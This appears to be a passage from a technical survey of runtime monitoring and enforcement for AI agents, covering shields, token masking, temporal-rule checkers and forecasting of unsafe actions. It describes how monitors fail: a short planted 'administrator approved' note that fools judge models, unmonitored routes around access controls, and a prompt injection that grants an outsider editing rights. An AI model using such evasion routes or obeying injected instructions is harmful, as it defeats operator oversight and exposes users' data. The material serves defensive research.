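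Let Σ be the set of all events, O the only-observable ones, and U the set of runs that can occur. Write σ[i] for the first i events of a run σ, and Σ∗O for all finite sequences that end in an event from O. A rule P passes the central test if, for every run σ in U:

σ ∉ P ⟹ there is an i such that σ[i] ∉ Σ∗O and, for every continuation τ, σ[i]τ ∉ P ∩ U

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets three conditions. First, every run that breaks the rule must have a beginning that can no longer lead to a permitted run and that doesn't end in an event the monitor can only observe. The other two conditions are technical: the rule must permit a system that has done nothing yet, and an algorithm must be able to tell whether any given beginning can still lead to a permitted run.

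Two rules illustrate the test. The login rule forbids anyone to log in for at least 3 time units after a failure. The monitor can only observe failures and clock ticks, but it can prevent logins. In the sequence *fail, tick, tick, login*, the login would break the rule, so the monitor can refuse it. The monitor only has to count the ticks since the last failure, and doesn't have to foresee or prevent the failure itself.

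Under the delivery rule, a system must deliver within 3 time units of a request. After *request, tick, tick, tick*, the system has not yet broken the rule, because it could still deliver before the next tick. A fourth tick without a delivery would break it, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Halting the system wouldn't prevent the violation, because the system could then never deliver. In a run where only ticks follow the request, every beginning after which the rule can no longer be satisfied ends in a tick, so the rule fails the test.

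Both rules have equivalents for AI agents. A company might forbid an agent from redeploying a service for three minutes after a deployment fails. The harness can enforce this rule because it can detect the failure, track the time, and control the redeployment call. The company might also require a customer-service agent to transfer a customer to a person within three minutes of being asked. If the agent keeps trying to solve the problem itself, a monitor that can only block its actions can't make the transfer happen.

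Whether a monitor can enforce a deadline can depend on how the rule measures time. Schneider observes that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in execution steps, because halting the program stops the count. Suppose the customer-service agent had to make the transfer within its next three tool calls. If the first two calls were for something else, the harness could refuse any third call except the transfer. The agent would then never break the rule, even if it never made the transfer.

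A monitor can also prevent more if it can act itself. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that can cause some events just before the clock ticks. One of the paper's example rules, taken from European data protection law, requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. If the company's software hasn't deleted the data by the end of that period, the monitor makes the software delete it. Likewise, a harness could itself transfer the waiting customer's chat. This only works for actions that the monitor can carry out without the agent, so a harness couldn't write the correct diagnosis that an agent has failed to produce.

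In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) distinguish between events that a monitor can insert, suppress, both insert and suppress, or only observe. They prove that giving a monitor more control over an event never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe events, without inserting or suppressing any, can enforce only rules that no run could break.

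This theorem formalizes the critics' objection. It applies to a company that only receives a rented agent's logs, but not to one that can also refuse the agent's next call, because that call is a controllable event.

### Tokens, tool calls and smaller events

Schneider allows a step to be anything from a memory access to a method call, and the proofs work the same way for each. But a monitor acts just before a step, so what counts as "before the action" depends on which steps it intercepts.

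If the events are tool calls, the monitor acts after generation and before execution, as Fatmi's boundary does.

If the events are tokens, a monitor can intervene while the model is writing a tool call. Transparency determines how early it can do so. Suppose the model must never write a call that deletes `vol-7`. When the text reads `delete_volume(volume="vol-`, the model could still name `vol-4`, so a transparent monitor must let it continue. Even `vol-7` may not be enough, because another digit could turn it into `vol-70`. Only the closing quotation mark settles which volume the call names. A monitor that withholds that token prevents the model from completing the call, although most of the text has already been generated.

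*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies rules about the order of tool calls while the model is writing them and lets the model look for a different action that complies.

A transparent monitor enforcing a rule about which calls the model may write has no basis for intervening before the first token of the call, because the model could still write something else. The exception would be if the monitor could rule out every alternative. Khoury and Hallé note that this is sometimes possible for ordinary programs, because analyzing the code can show that certain runs are impossible. It is rarely possible for a language model, because the model assigns some probability to every possible next token.

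An operator who wants to intervene before generation must therefore either adopt a stricter rule or predict the call. A stricter rule, such as removing the deletion tool or using a shield to rule out some choices in advance, may also prevent deletions that would have been fine. A monitor that predicts the call from the model's activations or chain of thought will sometimes stop a run that would have complied, and it can't predict calls that show no sign in that evidence.

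Events can also be smaller than a tool call, because a single command-line call can set off many operations. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, shows the same rule written for two sets of tools. The rule forbids the agent to upload a file that it has copied from a confidential list of servers, unless it has since rewritten the file. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to each operation directly. With a general command-line tool, each event is a string of text, and the rule only approximates what its writer wanted, because a command can copy a file in many ways and a rule that matches particular words will miss some of them.

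*ActPlane* (2026) finds that checks on tool calls cannot detect violations of many rules about the order of events or the movement of data, and enforces those rules in the operating system instead. A monitor at that level acts too late to stop the tool call from running, because the harness has already dispatched the command, but it can still prevent the harm by acting before the command reads, copies or uploads a particular file.

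The table shows what each choice of event would mean for the deletion of `vol-7`.

| Event that the monitor intercepts | What already exists | What the monitor can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| A token | Part of the tool call | The completion of the call |
| A tool call | The complete candidate action | Its dispatch |
| An operation at the storage service | A dispatched call, perhaps with other effects | The deletion itself |
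| The agent's next tool call, after a log of the deletion arrives | The deletion's effect | Further deletions |

### Errors, delays and bypasses

The original theory assumes that a monitor can always determine whether an event breaks the rule. That is reasonable for a list of protected volumes, but much less so for a rule against emailing personal data, which requires a person or a model to judge what an email contains. Ray shows that, for a single decision based on fixed information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false alarms, and combining or repackaging the same information cannot lower it.

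The trade-off between missing violations and blocking acceptable instructions can be severe. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face planted malicious instructions. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. When calibrated to miss no more than 10 percent of violations, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed only 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the acceptable instructions. With a target of 5 percent, the calibration procedure set every judge to block everything. A monitor can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still block too many acceptable instructions to be usable. These results are weak evidence about the best current monitors, because the judges included small models and saw the instructions without the context of a task.

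An attacker can make the judgments worse without changing the action. Ray added a 16-token note to the text the judges read, stating that an administrator had approved the request in advance. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

Another assumption is that the program's later behaviour doesn't depend on the monitor. This isn't a problem if the monitor halts the program, but a typical harness refuses the call, tells the agent, and lets it try something else. Ray ran a small agent through 949 attack scenarios with and without a gate. The attacks succeeded 45 times without the gate and 4 times with it, but the gate blocked 78 percent of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray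 takes those 5 as evidence that blocking an agent can lead it into violations it would otherwise have avoided. An operator therefore can't predict how well a gate will perform just by applying it to logs from an agent that ran without one.

The basic theory also ignores the time a monitor needs. For rules with deadlines, Hublet and colleagues require the interval between clock ticks to be longer than the combined time for the system to report and respond, for two messages to travel between the system and the monitor, and for the monitor to decide. If these take 20, 2 × 10 and 500 milliseconds, the total is 540 milliseconds, so the monitor can keep up with a clock that ticks once a second but not with one that ticks ten times a second.

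For controllable events, a slow monitor only makes the agent slower, because the harness can wait for it. The delay grows quickly if the events are tokens. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and the monitor spends half a second on each, a call that would have taken one second to write takes about 50 seconds.

Finally, the proofs assume that the monitor has no gaps in its coverage and that the program can't tamper with it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule against sending works only if its definition of "send" includes them all.

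*Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this went wrong at the Australian telecommunications company Optus, where an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of the country's population in 2022. Optus had an access control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface still open to the internet never invoked it. In the paper's reconstruction, the rule required users to log in before any access to the interface. The monitor applied the rule correctly to every event it received, but the software never reported access through the old interface as an event. Similarly, an agent could delete `vol-7` with the `delete_volume` tool, a command-line instruction or a script that calls the storage service directly, and the harness has to recognise each of these as a deletion before a rule against deletions can apply.

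## Restricting the options before the model chooses

An operator can intervene before a model writes anything by limiting the model's options, which doesn't require predicting what it will write. Engineers tried this on simpler learning systems before language models could call tools, and that work shows the benefits of restricting options early and the information needed to do it.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn higher numerical rewards, but it may try dangerous actions along the way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed adding a component called a shield, which comes in two versions. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A post-posed shield lets the program choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both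 prevent unsafe actions from being executed, but only the preemptive shield intervenes before the program chooses.

The paper's main example is a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The controller tries to save energy within these rules, so it has to learn how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

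Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 95 litres. Opening the valve would do no immediate harm, but it would then have to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 6 litres would flow in and none would flow out, and the tank would overflow. So the shield removes "open" from the list whenever the level is above 93 litres, because 93 plus 6 is still below 100. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the controller may open it again.

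Software computes these limits in advance from the safety rule and a rough model of the tank. It treats the problem as a game with 602 states, in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent changes the water level in any way the model allows. An action is unsafe if it would let the opponent force a violation, and the shield removes all unsafe actions and no others. Because every action has already been checked, the shield doesn't need a prediction of which one the controller will pick.

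*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two positions on several tasks. In one, a car had to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. The pre-shielded agent, which chose from safe actions throughout its training, scored 6,912 on average (lower is better). The post-shielded agent, whose choices the shield corrected, scored 11,371. Choosing the replacement actions to minimise the score lowered the post-shielded result only to 10,768.

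Brorholt and colleagues' explanation is that the pre-shielded agent learned the best way to drive within the limits, while the post-shielded agent may have learned an unsafe way of driving that the shield then kept interrupting. But they added the post-shield only after training, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues also used post-posed shields during training. Part of the gap may therefore come from learning with the shield in place rather than from restricting the options before the agent chooses. This matters for language models because an operator who restricts a finished model is in the same position as someone who adds a shield after training.

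Newer shields can also tolerate some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that calculates, for each action, the chance of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield lists the actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as a 5 percent chance within 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it lists the least risky ones, so a preemptive shield can still offer the agent a dangerous action.

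Pranger and Könighofer report that researchers have rarely used shields in practice, partly because someone has to build a model of the environment. That model is harder to build for a language agent. The tank controller has two actions, while a language model can write an enormous number of different tool calls, and few companies could reliably model everything their software might do in response.

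### Masking the next token

A language model does have a manageable list of options at each step, namely the tokens it could write next. Constrained decoding restricts that list. Before the system picks a token, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p* gives the model's original probabilities, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

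q(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A)

In the disk-space example, suppose the model is about to name its next step and each option is a single token. It gives "delete" a probability of 0.6, "list" 0.3 and "ask" 0.1. If the operator forbids deletion, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.4. Dividing each by 0.4 raises "list" to 0.75 and "ask" to 0.25.

This intervention comes strictly before the action is generated, since no token of the deletion exists yet, and it needs no prediction. The model still favours deletion, but the system cannot pick it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) also distinguishes what a model prefers from what the decoder can emit, and adds that masking does not guarantee that the output has the right meaning.

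Masking can distort the model's probabilities when a rule depends on several tokens. The mask normally checks only whether the text so far could still become something permitted, not how likely the model is to continue that way. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 may continue with any digits, but one that starts with 0 must be all zeros, so 17 strings are permitted. If the model assigns every string the same probability, it should produce each permitted one with probability 1/17. With masking, it starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining zeros, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

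The same thing could happen to a storage volume. Suppose the operator forbids deleting `vol-7` but allows other deletions. Without the mask, the model would choose "delete" with probability 0.6, then name `vol-7` 95 percent of the time and `vol-4` 5 percent of the time. The mask must allow "delete" because `vol-4` is a permitted target. It then blocks `vol-7`, which leaves only `vol-4`.

| Action | Model's own probability | With token masking | With whole actions rescaled |
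|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `vol-7` | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete `vol-4` | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| List files | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ask the engineer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The last column shows what the model would do if the system discarded every forbidden action and sampled again. Masking instead makes an unlikely deletion the most likely action. If `vol-4` holds an older copy of the same database, the rule protects one backup but makes the model more likely to delete another.

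To correct the distortion, software has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will then complete something permitted. In the example, that chance is 0.05 after "delete" and 1 after the other options. Computing it exactly is impractical for real models, and Özgü and colleagues found that a method based on repeated sampling ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. They trained a small program to estimate the chance instead. Its better versions brought the output about four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and took at most 25 percent longer. They tested it on database queries and a formal notation for logic, so its value for safety rules is unknown. The correction also brings back the need to predict what the model will write, which plain masking avoids.

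### A proposal to make unsafe actions impossible

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, want to use masking as a main safeguard for company agents. They consider it fragile to let a model write anything and filter the result, because someone has to anticipate every possible violation. In their framework, which they developed at Snapchat, a set of tests defines the safe actions, *C*. The system gives every action outside *C* a probability of zero and rescales the others:

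P_safe(a) = P(a) / P(C) if a is in C, and 0 otherwise

Here P(C) is the total probability that the model gives to safe actions. As Cao and colleagues state, the formula preserves the model's order of preference among safe actions, and it corresponds to the last column of the table. But they propose to implement it by masking tokens, which can change that order. In the second-to-last column, which corresponds to token masking, deleting `vol-4` becomes more likely than both of the options the model preferred to it.

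Defining *C* also requires someone to anticipate violations, just as a filter does. Masking is harder than filtering because it has to work on unfinished text. That is feasible for a rule that a database query may only read data, since a few keywords show whether the query complies. It is much less feasible for a ban on sending personal data, another of Cao and colleagues' examples, because half a sentence rarely shows what the whole will disclose. They report no experiments, so nobody can yet judge the framework's safety or overhead from the paper.

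Diffusion language models could ease the problem of unfinished text. They start with a noisy version of a whole passage and refine it over many steps, so software can inspect a provisional draft of the entire tool call at each step. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses this to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to share a report with Alice for viewing only, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to give an outsider editing rights. The system derives its policy from the user's request alone and pushes the recipient and permission fields back to allowed values at every step.

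When Cardei and colleagues supplied the correct policy for each task, no attacks succeeded, even when the attacker tuned the injection to the defence. When a language model inferred the policy from the request instead, the result depended on how well it did so. The mechanism can enforce a policy such as "share only with Alice", but a person or system must first establish that Alice is the right recipient.

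### Enforcing the order of tool calls

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can require a customer-service agent to identify a customer before opening an order. It keeps a list of past tool calls and their results, and translates the rules into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once) checks whether adding the call to the list would break a rule.

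If a tool call would break a rule, Agent-C discards the text back to the name of the tool and has the model try again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error instead of a call. In the published algorithm, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as the model writes it, but checks the rules only once all the arguments are complete. The rule check therefore happens after the candidate action exists, later than the paper's description of enforcement during token generation suggests. For models that run on a provider's servers and do not expose their token probabilities, Agent-C waits for the whole response and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule.

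The evaluation used simulated customer-service conversations, including 115 ordinary retail tasks and 17 in which the user tried to get the agent to break the rules. The table gives the retail results as percentages. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, and harm means the agent broke a rule and achieved the malicious user's goal.

| Model | Control | Rules followed, ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm, malicious users |
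|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 |

The perfect scores for following rules are expected, since the system refuses every call its rules forbid. The completion figures are more informative because they show that the agents could still complete tasks under the restriction. However, these figures somewhat overstate the benefit, since an agent without controls gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may break fewer rules without such controls. On the ordinary tasks, Agent-C also raised Qwen3-32B's average running time from 333 to 480 seconds.

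A further test with the smaller Qwen3-8B isolates the effect of intervening earlier. One version backtracked within the model's output, while the other waited for the full response and then prompted the model again. Both followed the rules every time. The version that backtracked completed 42.1 percent of the retail tasks, compared with 36.5 percent for the other, and generated about 40 percent fewer tokens. In this test, as with the shielded car, intervening earlier improved the agent's performance but did not make it safer.

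### Withholding a tool or a permission

The simplest restriction is to withhold the tool that an action requires. Cao and colleagues show a configuration in which a code-review agent may use two tools on the code-hosting service, one to fetch a proposed change and one to post a comment. The agent has no tool for merging the change, no matter what instructions appear in its context.

Withholding a tool and withholding a permission take effect at different points. If the operator removes `delete_volume` from the list of tools, the model will usually not write the call, because nothing in its context mentions it. If it does, the harness rejects the call. If the operator instead gives the agent read-only credentials, the model can write the call and the harness can send it, but the storage service rejects it. Read-only credentials therefore take effect later, but they also block deletion by other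 routes, such as the command line.

This approach follows the principle of least privilege from security engineering, under which a program should have only the authority its task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the principle to agents. It treats every tool the model can see as authority the model already has, and proposes showing high-risk tools only when the task calls for them.

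A milder option is to leave the tools in place and tell the model how powerful each one is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gives the example of two tools that can both complete a task, one that edits a single record and one that can edit the entire database. An agent that doesn't know the difference has no reason to prefer the safer tool. But the model still makes the choice, and the paper notes that an agent may ignore the information about privilege after the weaker tool fails. If the operator withholds the stronger tool, the agent can't switch to it when the weaker one fails.

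### Whether early restrictions need a monitor

Defenders of monitoring argue that many of these controls depend on it, although critics can present them all as alternatives. The tank's shield needs a sensor reading of the water level to determine whether to offer "open". Alshiekh and colleagues write that when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, a model of which actions are unsafe is "unavoidable". The shield must also receive that state at every step. Pranger and Könighofer's software likewise needs a function that translates each new observation into a state of the model.

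Agent-C depends on observation in the same way. It checks the record of an earlier call that identified the customer to decide whether the agent may open an order. Before allowing a refund, it looks up how the customer originally paid. So the defenders are right that runtime observation can shape an action before the model generates it. At that point, the monitor supplies information about the world and the agent's past, not a signal that the agent is about to misbehave.

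These restrictions can fail when the information behind them is wrong or out of date. If the tank's sensor reads 90 when the level is 95, the shield will allow an action that can cause an overflow. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data it consults. But a colleague might delete a second backup after the harness confirms that it exists and before the agent deletes `vol-7`.

The critics can answer that fixed restrictions avoid all of these problems. Withholding the merge tool from a reviewing agent requires no sensor, no record of past calls and no up-to-date view of the system. The agent still lacks the tool if a log is delayed or a monitor crashes. This is a strong argument for using fixed restrictions to block actions that the agent never needs.

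Fixed bans are a problem for actions that are sometimes necessary, because they block the acceptable uses along with the harmful ones. The engineer asked the agent to free disk space, but an agent that cannot delete anything can only report what it would remove. Someone then has to do the blocked work by hand or leave it undone.

Restrictions can also impair behaviour that the operator did not mean to restrict. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces a failure in a working agent system to a mask meant only to enforce an output format. The mask blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, so several models stopped using tools.

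Restricting the options can also make a model more likely to choose a tool when it should choose none. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, restricted small models to naming one of ten tools or answering "None". With the smallest model and English requests, adding this restriction to one-line answers raised the share of correct tool choices from 16.5 to 43 percent. But when no tool was suitable, the share of correct "None" answers fell from 59 to 35.5 percent. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A list of permitted tools raised one model's accuracy at selecting them from 49.5 to 78.1 percent, while another model's reliability score on a different test fell from 83.6 to 60.9 percent. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones may cope better. But if an agent can delete data, a restriction that makes it more likely to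 act when it shouldn't is a safety problem as well as a loss of usefulness.

An operator can recover some of the lost usefulness by making the restriction conditional, for instance by offering the deletion tool only for volumes that have a second copy. The agent could then finish the engineer's task, but the harness would have to check for the copy each time.

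## Forecasting an action from earlier steps and written reasoning

A restriction that depends only on whether a second copy exists treats careful and careless agents alike. To interrupt only the runs that are likely to go wrong, an operator has to forecast which ones those are. Before the next action, the operator can read the record of what the agent has already done and the reasoning that the model writes before its tool call.

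### Learning from past runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely the rest of an agent's run is to stay safe, whereas most checks on an agent's record apply a fixed rule to the steps so far. In the paper's example, a user asks a household agent to make dinner. The agent puts water on the stove and then receives a second task, such as fetching a package from the porch. The safety rule forbids leaving the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and walking to the porch are each harmless, so a monitor that checks each step separately detects no violation until the 10 minutes are up.

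The ProbGuard system first reduces each situation to the answers to a few yes/no questions, called predicates, and ignores everything else. The questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least 10 minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and a person who knows the domain marks the unsafe ones. In this example, the unsafe state is that the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for at least 10 minutes.

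It then learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. A Markov chain gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, based only on the current state and not on how the agent reached it. The software estimates these probabilities by counting. In the stove example, 184 recorded steps began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17 percent.

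Counting alone would give a probability of zero to any move that the recorded runs happen not to contain. ProbGuard can correct for this by adding one imaginary observation of every possible move:

p(i → j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves out of state i, and k_i is the number of possible moves from state i. If a state has three possible moves and one of them never occurred in 30 observations, the formula gives that move a probability of 1/33, or about 3 percent.

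The chain yields the chance that a run will never reach an unsafe state. Take some invented numbers. With the stove on, the agent turns it off and finishes 75 percent of the time, and leaves the kitchen 25 percent of the time. Once it has left, it returns within 10 minutes half the time. Let x be the chance of staying safe while the agent is in the kitchen with the stove on, and y the chance after it has left:

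x = 0.75 + 0.25y

y = 0.5x

The solution is x = 0.86 and y = 0.43. ProbGuard intervenes when the current value falls below a threshold that the operator sets. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on. With 0.7, it intervenes only once the agent has left the kitchen. With 0.4, it doesn't intervene before the violation.

The paper's illustration also uses an estimate of 0.86 and a threshold of 0.9. ProbGuard adds an alert to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky move, so the agent can turn off the stove before leaving. In a stricter mode, ProbGuard halts the agent.

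Both modes can act before the model generates the harmful action, and neither has to predict the action's wording. The monitor can even make a forecast before the agent's first step, using the outcomes of earlier runs. For example, if 12 of 30 earlier clean-up jobs ended with a lost backup, a new job's estimated chance of staying safe is about 0.6.

### How early the warnings came, and what they cost

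Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Alert in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
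| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The alert reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the task completions the agent achieved without a monitor. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent but kept less than a fifth of the completions. At least 87 percent of the runs with halting ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. This is probably because only about 59 percent of the agent's unmonitored runs stayed safe, so an accurate forecast would put many tasks below 0.9 at the start.

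The alert also did better than halting at a lenient threshold of 0.3, which let the agent complete about as many tasks but left twice as much unsafe behaviour. An alerted agent can look for a safer way to finish the task. It can also ignore the alert, and ProbGuard does not override its choice.

ProbGuard's early-warning figures come from a different test, on Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and uses no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds in advance. The longest warning was for a rule that a car must stop within 10 seconds of meeting a yellow light at a stop line, so the warning came several seconds before the 10-second countdown began.

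Other warnings at this threshold were much shorter. In three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second ahead, and one of these came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs to compute an estimate. A threshold of 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but acting on its warnings would also stop safe drives. The false-alarm rate was 75 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7.

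### When new runs do not resemble old ones

In both tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned a separate chain for each scenario or task from 30 runs of it. The results therefore show how well ProbGuard forecasts when it has already learned from 30 runs of the same situation. A company whose agent handles thousands of similar refunds would have roughly that kind of data, but an engineer who asks an agent to clean up an unusual server would not.

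Thirty runs are also too few for a statistical guarantee. The researchers calculate how many runs would give 95 percent confidence that the estimated chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the truth. Driving requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household tasks, for which they use a stricter form of the guarantee, require between 530 and about 100,000. They deliberately kept the number low to test whether the warnings would be useful with realistic amounts of data.

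More data would not help if the predicates leave out something important. Suppose they record that a server holds a backup volume, but not whether a second copy exists. If 95 of 100 earlier runs on such servers ended safely because a second copy existed, the chain estimates a 95 percent chance of staying safe even when the server holds the only copy. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover such errors. The chain also makes its estimate from the current state alone, so an agent that has already ignored two alerts gets the same estimate as one that has ignored none, unless a predicate records the difference.

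ProbGuard collects an agent's runs before deployment and does not update the chain afterwards. If a company replaces the model behind its agent, the chain still describes the old agent's behavior, so the company has to collect new runs before it can trust the forecasts.

### Sampling the agent's next steps

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes TRAC, a system that needs no past runs because the model itself produces possible futures. TRAC expresses rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A language model labels each step with simple facts, and ordinary software applies the rule to those facts. After each step, the software rewrites the rule to contain only what remains to be done. For example, if the agent must pick something up and later put it down, then once it has picked something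 up, the rewritten rule is that it must eventually put something down.

The work is divided this way because language models are poor at judging rules about the order of events on their own, as Alamdari and colleagues found. When the rule was simply that one event must follow another, smaller models began to make more mistakes once the events were about 10 steps apart. The strongest models tested handled this rule but showed the same decline on a complex one.

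To forecast, TRAC has the agent's model write several possible continuations and checks each against the rule:

estimated risk = continuations that break the rule / continuations sampled

If the risk reaches a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways. It can sample five outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add the unfulfilled part of the rule to the prompt. Or it can take the next step from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

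Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions in text-based simulations of truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments, looking three steps ahead. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention reduced violations without a significant loss of task performance. Different interventions helped in different combinations, so an operator would have to test them on their own agent.

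TRAC makes the distinction between predicting an action and generating it less clear, because it checks whether the model is likely to write a harmful action by having it write some drafts. The drafts are never sent to a tool, and the model has not yet written the action that will be, but one of the drafts may already closely resemble it.

Sampling five continuations of three steps each would mean generating 15 extra outputs for every real one. A small sample also tends to miss rare events. If the model would break a rule in one continuation out of 100, five samples have a 95 percent chance of containing no violation. And because the forecast receives no new input after the current step, it can't account for what a tool would return. If the agent deletes `vol-7` only after a misleading search result, samples taken before the search may not include the deletion.

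The forecast also depends on how accurately the language models label the facts. They labelled only 77 to 79 percent correctly in the delivery simulation, although most of the models reached 98 or 99 percent in the other two simulations.

### Reading the reasoning before the tool call

The chain of thought can contain evidence that is missing from the record of earlier steps. In the disk-space example, the record shows only that the agent listed the volumes. The reasoning shows that the agent chose `vol-7` because nothing has read from it for months, and that it has not checked whether another copy of the data exists. The tool call that follows would look the same if the agent had checked.

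Many models write a special marker where their reasoning ends. The software that runs the model can stop there, pass the reasoning to a monitor and let the model continue only if the monitor approves. In the disk-space example, the reasoning runs from 0.4 to 2.6 seconds, so if the monitor takes half a second, the first token of the tool call appears at 3.1 seconds instead of 2.6. The server also has to keep the model's intermediate results in memory during the pause or recompute them afterwards.

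The operator can avoid most of this delay by letting the model write the tool call while the monitor reads. In the example, the monitor would finish at 3.1 seconds, before the harness dispatches the call at 3.5. The harness has to wait only if the monitor hasn't finished by then. Blocking the call then is enough to save the backup, although the model still generates the deletion. A pause before the first token matters more when the output goes straight to a reader.

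When the reasoning is long, the monitor can start reading before the model has finished. But early forecasts are less reliable, because models often consider an option and then reject it. A model might write that deleting `vol-7` would free the most space and, two sentences later, that the volume is tagged "backup" and the engineer should decide. A monitor that stopped the run after the first sentence would have stopped an agent that was going to leave the decision to the engineer.

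How a monitor is connected determines when it reads the reasoning. A monitor fed by ordinary telemetry receives the reasoning only with the finished tool call, and only if the operator has turned on content capture. A company that rents a model usually can't stop it between the reasoning and the tool call, and many providers pass on only a summary of the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) distinguishes safeguards and interventions at inference time, while the model is producing its output, from monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts. A safeguard at inference time could use the reasoning to stop a tool call, whereas closing an account can only prevent later ones.

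### Why the reasoning should reveal anything

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model reasons in ordinary language, a monitor has a chance to notice an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations wrote the paper. It gives two reasons to expect the written reasoning to be informative. First, a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to.

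The first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on habit, but it applies only to difficult tasks. Choosing the largest volume from a list and deleting it is easy, so a model could do it without writing any reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning is therefore better evidence that an agent isn't carrying out an elaborate plan than it is evidence that the agent's next command is safe.

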